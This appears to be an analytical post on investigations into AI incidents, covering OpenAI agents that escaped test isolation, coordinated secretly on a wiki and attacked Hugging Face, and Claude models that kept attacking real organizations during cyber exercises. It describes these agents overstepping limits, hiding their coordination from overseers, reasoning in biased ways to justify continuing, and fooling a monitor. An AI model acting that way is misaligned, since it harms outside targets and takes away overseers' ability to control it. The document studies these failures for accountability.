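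OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They admit that the risk that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

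### Objections to the terms

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting respected researchers, but object that a company with a financial interest in the result chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They report that one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation" because it depended so heavily on AI analysis. Another, Ajeya Cotra, said the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

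Greenblatt said that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when OpenAI gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but if it had kept to the original strict limit of two days, they might have published a substantially wrong account.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the exact instructions it had given the agents.

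A larger omission from OpenAI's account emerged in September. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged, after staying quiet for weeks, that its agents had also used a German wiki to coordinate. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company knew about this before the attack on Hugging Face and kept it out of the outside inquiry. Part of his evidence is that visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses opened the wiki just before the agents' activity there stopped. This suggests that staff had noticed, but it doesn't show who they were or whether they told the people who restarted the tests in July.

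### Was OpenAI overconfident?

OpenAI's published account doesn't report what probability, if any, people assigned to an escape before the tests resumed, so nobody can calculate a real overconfidence score. But a rough estimate of the probability supported by the evidence shows why it matters whose knowledge is counted.

The company had three warnings in the six weeks from 26 May to 7 July, or one every two weeks. If such failures continued at the same rate, the chance of at least one more in the next two weeks would be:

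1 − e^(−1) = 63%

If the repairs in early July had removed three-quarters of the risk, the chance would still have been 22%. But leaders who knew only about the 5 July compromise had one warning in six weeks, which gives 8% by the same method. If they privately thought the chance was 1%, their score would be 0.9 on the evidence they had and 1.3 on the evidence the company had. A company can be more overconfident than its leaders when its staff don't share what they know.

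These figures are only illustrative. The warnings weren't independent, since they involved related models and the same internal service. Starting the count on the day of the first warning also exaggerates the rate. Most escapes would do less harm than the attack on Hugging Face.

One rival explanation is that the threat was new. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorized attack. Even one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they were surprised. Few people could have predicted that hundreds of agents would divide up the work and attack another company.

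Agents had escaped from tests before. In a report published in May, METR documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped from test environments or tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI had supplied information for the report. The novelty of the attack helps explain why OpenAI underestimated the damage the agents could do, but not why staff let a test continue after they had seen its isolation fail.

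Ordinary lapses explain more than overconfidence does. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) highlights gaps in monitoring and governance. A tired engineer might misjudge an alert, or a team might forget to tell another team what it saw, even if none of them believed the system was safe.

Overconfidence should produce errors mainly in one direction, whereas random lapses should sometimes make staff too cautious. All the known errors at OpenAI were in the unsafe direction, but this is partly because an investigation of a break-in won't include tests that staff stopped unnecessarily. A better comparison would use every alert from the same months. The decision on 27 June would look like a one-off mistake if on-call staff had stopped 40 of 100 tests after similar alerts, but like a policy of assuming that the isolation would hold if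 they had stopped none.

Some warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. A note asking for a missing file was easy to overlook in May, and OpenAI found many of the worrying patterns in its training only by searching for them after the attack. That excuse is much weaker for 27 June, because the responders identified the problem that day.

OpenAI's public statements also raise the question of dishonesty. On 21 July, it described its test environment as "highly isolated", although staff had seen that isolation fail several times in the previous two months. Whoever wrote the statement may not have known this, which would be another failure of communication. If they did know, the statement was misleading. OpenAI also said nothing about the wiki, which makes an innocent explanation harder to accept but doesn't show what its leaders believed in early July.

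The strongest evidence that OpenAI was overconfident is that it switched off other safeguards, relied on isolation, and kept relying on it after it had failed. Lapses in communication probably also contributed. The public evidence can't show how much each mattered, or whether anyone consciously accepted the risk to avoid delaying the tests.

### Anthropic's four intrusions

In Anthropic's incidents, an outside partner had built exercises in which Claude had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and Claude attacked real organizations. The four incidents involved four models and seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

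Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's outside inquiry thus helped uncover an intrusion before METR had examined it.

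Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search provides much better evidence than the first scan, but finding four known incidents is a small test. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the wider search, so even an estimate of the total based on the overlap between the two searches could not rule out incidents that both tend to miss. Planted examples would test the search better.

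### From operational failure to misalignment

On 30 July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to operational failures" than to misalignment. Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was part of a simulation, and Anthropic believed Claude meant it. On this view, the main fault was the open internet connection, and the models had attacked real targets by mistake.

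Anthropic changed its mind after a longer investigation. Researchers restarted the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. When the evidence showed more clearly that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 usually kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. An internal research model had originally stopped when it realized that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

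Anthropic now attributes the three incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in order to complete a task. The company has not yet studied the fourth incident in as much depth.

The change of assessment is clear evidence of overconfidence because Anthropic had published its earlier conclusion. Anthropic now says it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" and explains that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That was a good reason to publish the facts in July, but it could have done so without suggesting a cause.

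Dishonesty is a less convincing explanation, since Anthropic itself corrected the claim and published the worst transcript. Hindsight may have made the models' excuses look less believable to people who knew the targets were real. But the reruns are harder to dismiss as hindsight, because they tested what the models would do when the evidence changed.

### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated, so the audit could not have warned of problems in that situation.

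The omission doesn't by itself prove overconfidence, because a company can knowingly run an incomplete audit. To show that Anthropic trusted its audits too much, researchers would need to know how likely it thought this kind of behaviour was before release. Anthropic raised its overall misalignment rating to "low" in August, which suggests that it had previously thought the risk was smaller, but the rating covers much more than these incidents.

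A new kind of threat doesn't explain the incidents well, because Anthropic says it had already reported milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness. It says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of these behaviors could be. An ordinary lapse better explains the open internet connection, but not why Anthropic took months to notice. Trying to reach a harmless website before each test would probably have revealed the mistake.

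Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company is unsure how well these results apply to real situations. It also found that one of its new monitor types would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July.

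OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have made different errors. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings and allowed testing to continue. Anthropic has not reported that its staff dismissed comparable warnings, but it relied on tests that could not have revealed the problem and then drew too firm a conclusion from what its models wrote. The two cases don't show which company is more overconfident overall, because each company largely decided what the public could see.

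### Records an independent inquiry would need

METR has proposed that outside investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic is closer to this standard than the inquiry at OpenAI was. The agreement runs for eight weeks with an optional extension, covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

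Most of METR's list concerns why the models misbehaved. To find out whether a company was overconfident, investigators also need records of what people thought and decided:

| Record | Question it could answer |
| --- | --- |
| Every alert from the previous year and the response to it | Did staff usually assume that alerts were harmless? |
| Messages from staff who first noticed the behaviour | How serious did they think it was, and whom did they tell? |
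| Approval to start or restart each test | Who approved it, what did they know and what risk did they expect? |
| Earlier security tests of the isolated environment | How much confidence in it did the results justify? |
| Drafts of public statements and comments on them | Did the company believe what it published? |
| The same records from tests that caused no incident | Were the decisions before the incident unusual? |

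For OpenAI, the most useful record would be the approval to resume testing on 7 July. If it showed that leaders knew about the escapes and expected the repairs to prevent another, that would be strong evidence of overconfidence. If it listed a 20% chance of another escape, leaders had knowingly accepted the risk. If nobody wrote down a risk, investigators would have to rely on messages and interviews, and should treat confident recollections with caution.

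The investigators should choose the dates and questions themselves. A company has good reasons to protect trade secrets and security details, but an independent person should settle disputes over redactions. Staff need written permission to speak, including about their managers' mistakes. If there are too many transcripts for people to read, investigators should use models from more than one developer to review them and have people read a random sample, so that the investigation doesn't depend on a model involved in the incident.

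Governments can obtain some of these records without a company's consent. The Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A subpoena can produce internal messages, but staff who fear legal action may be less willing to explain them. A safety investigator with similar powers, like the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, could focus on causes instead of penalties.

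Developers should agree to these terms before an incident occurs. Afterward, a developer knows which dates and documents are embarrassing and can negotiate to leave them out.
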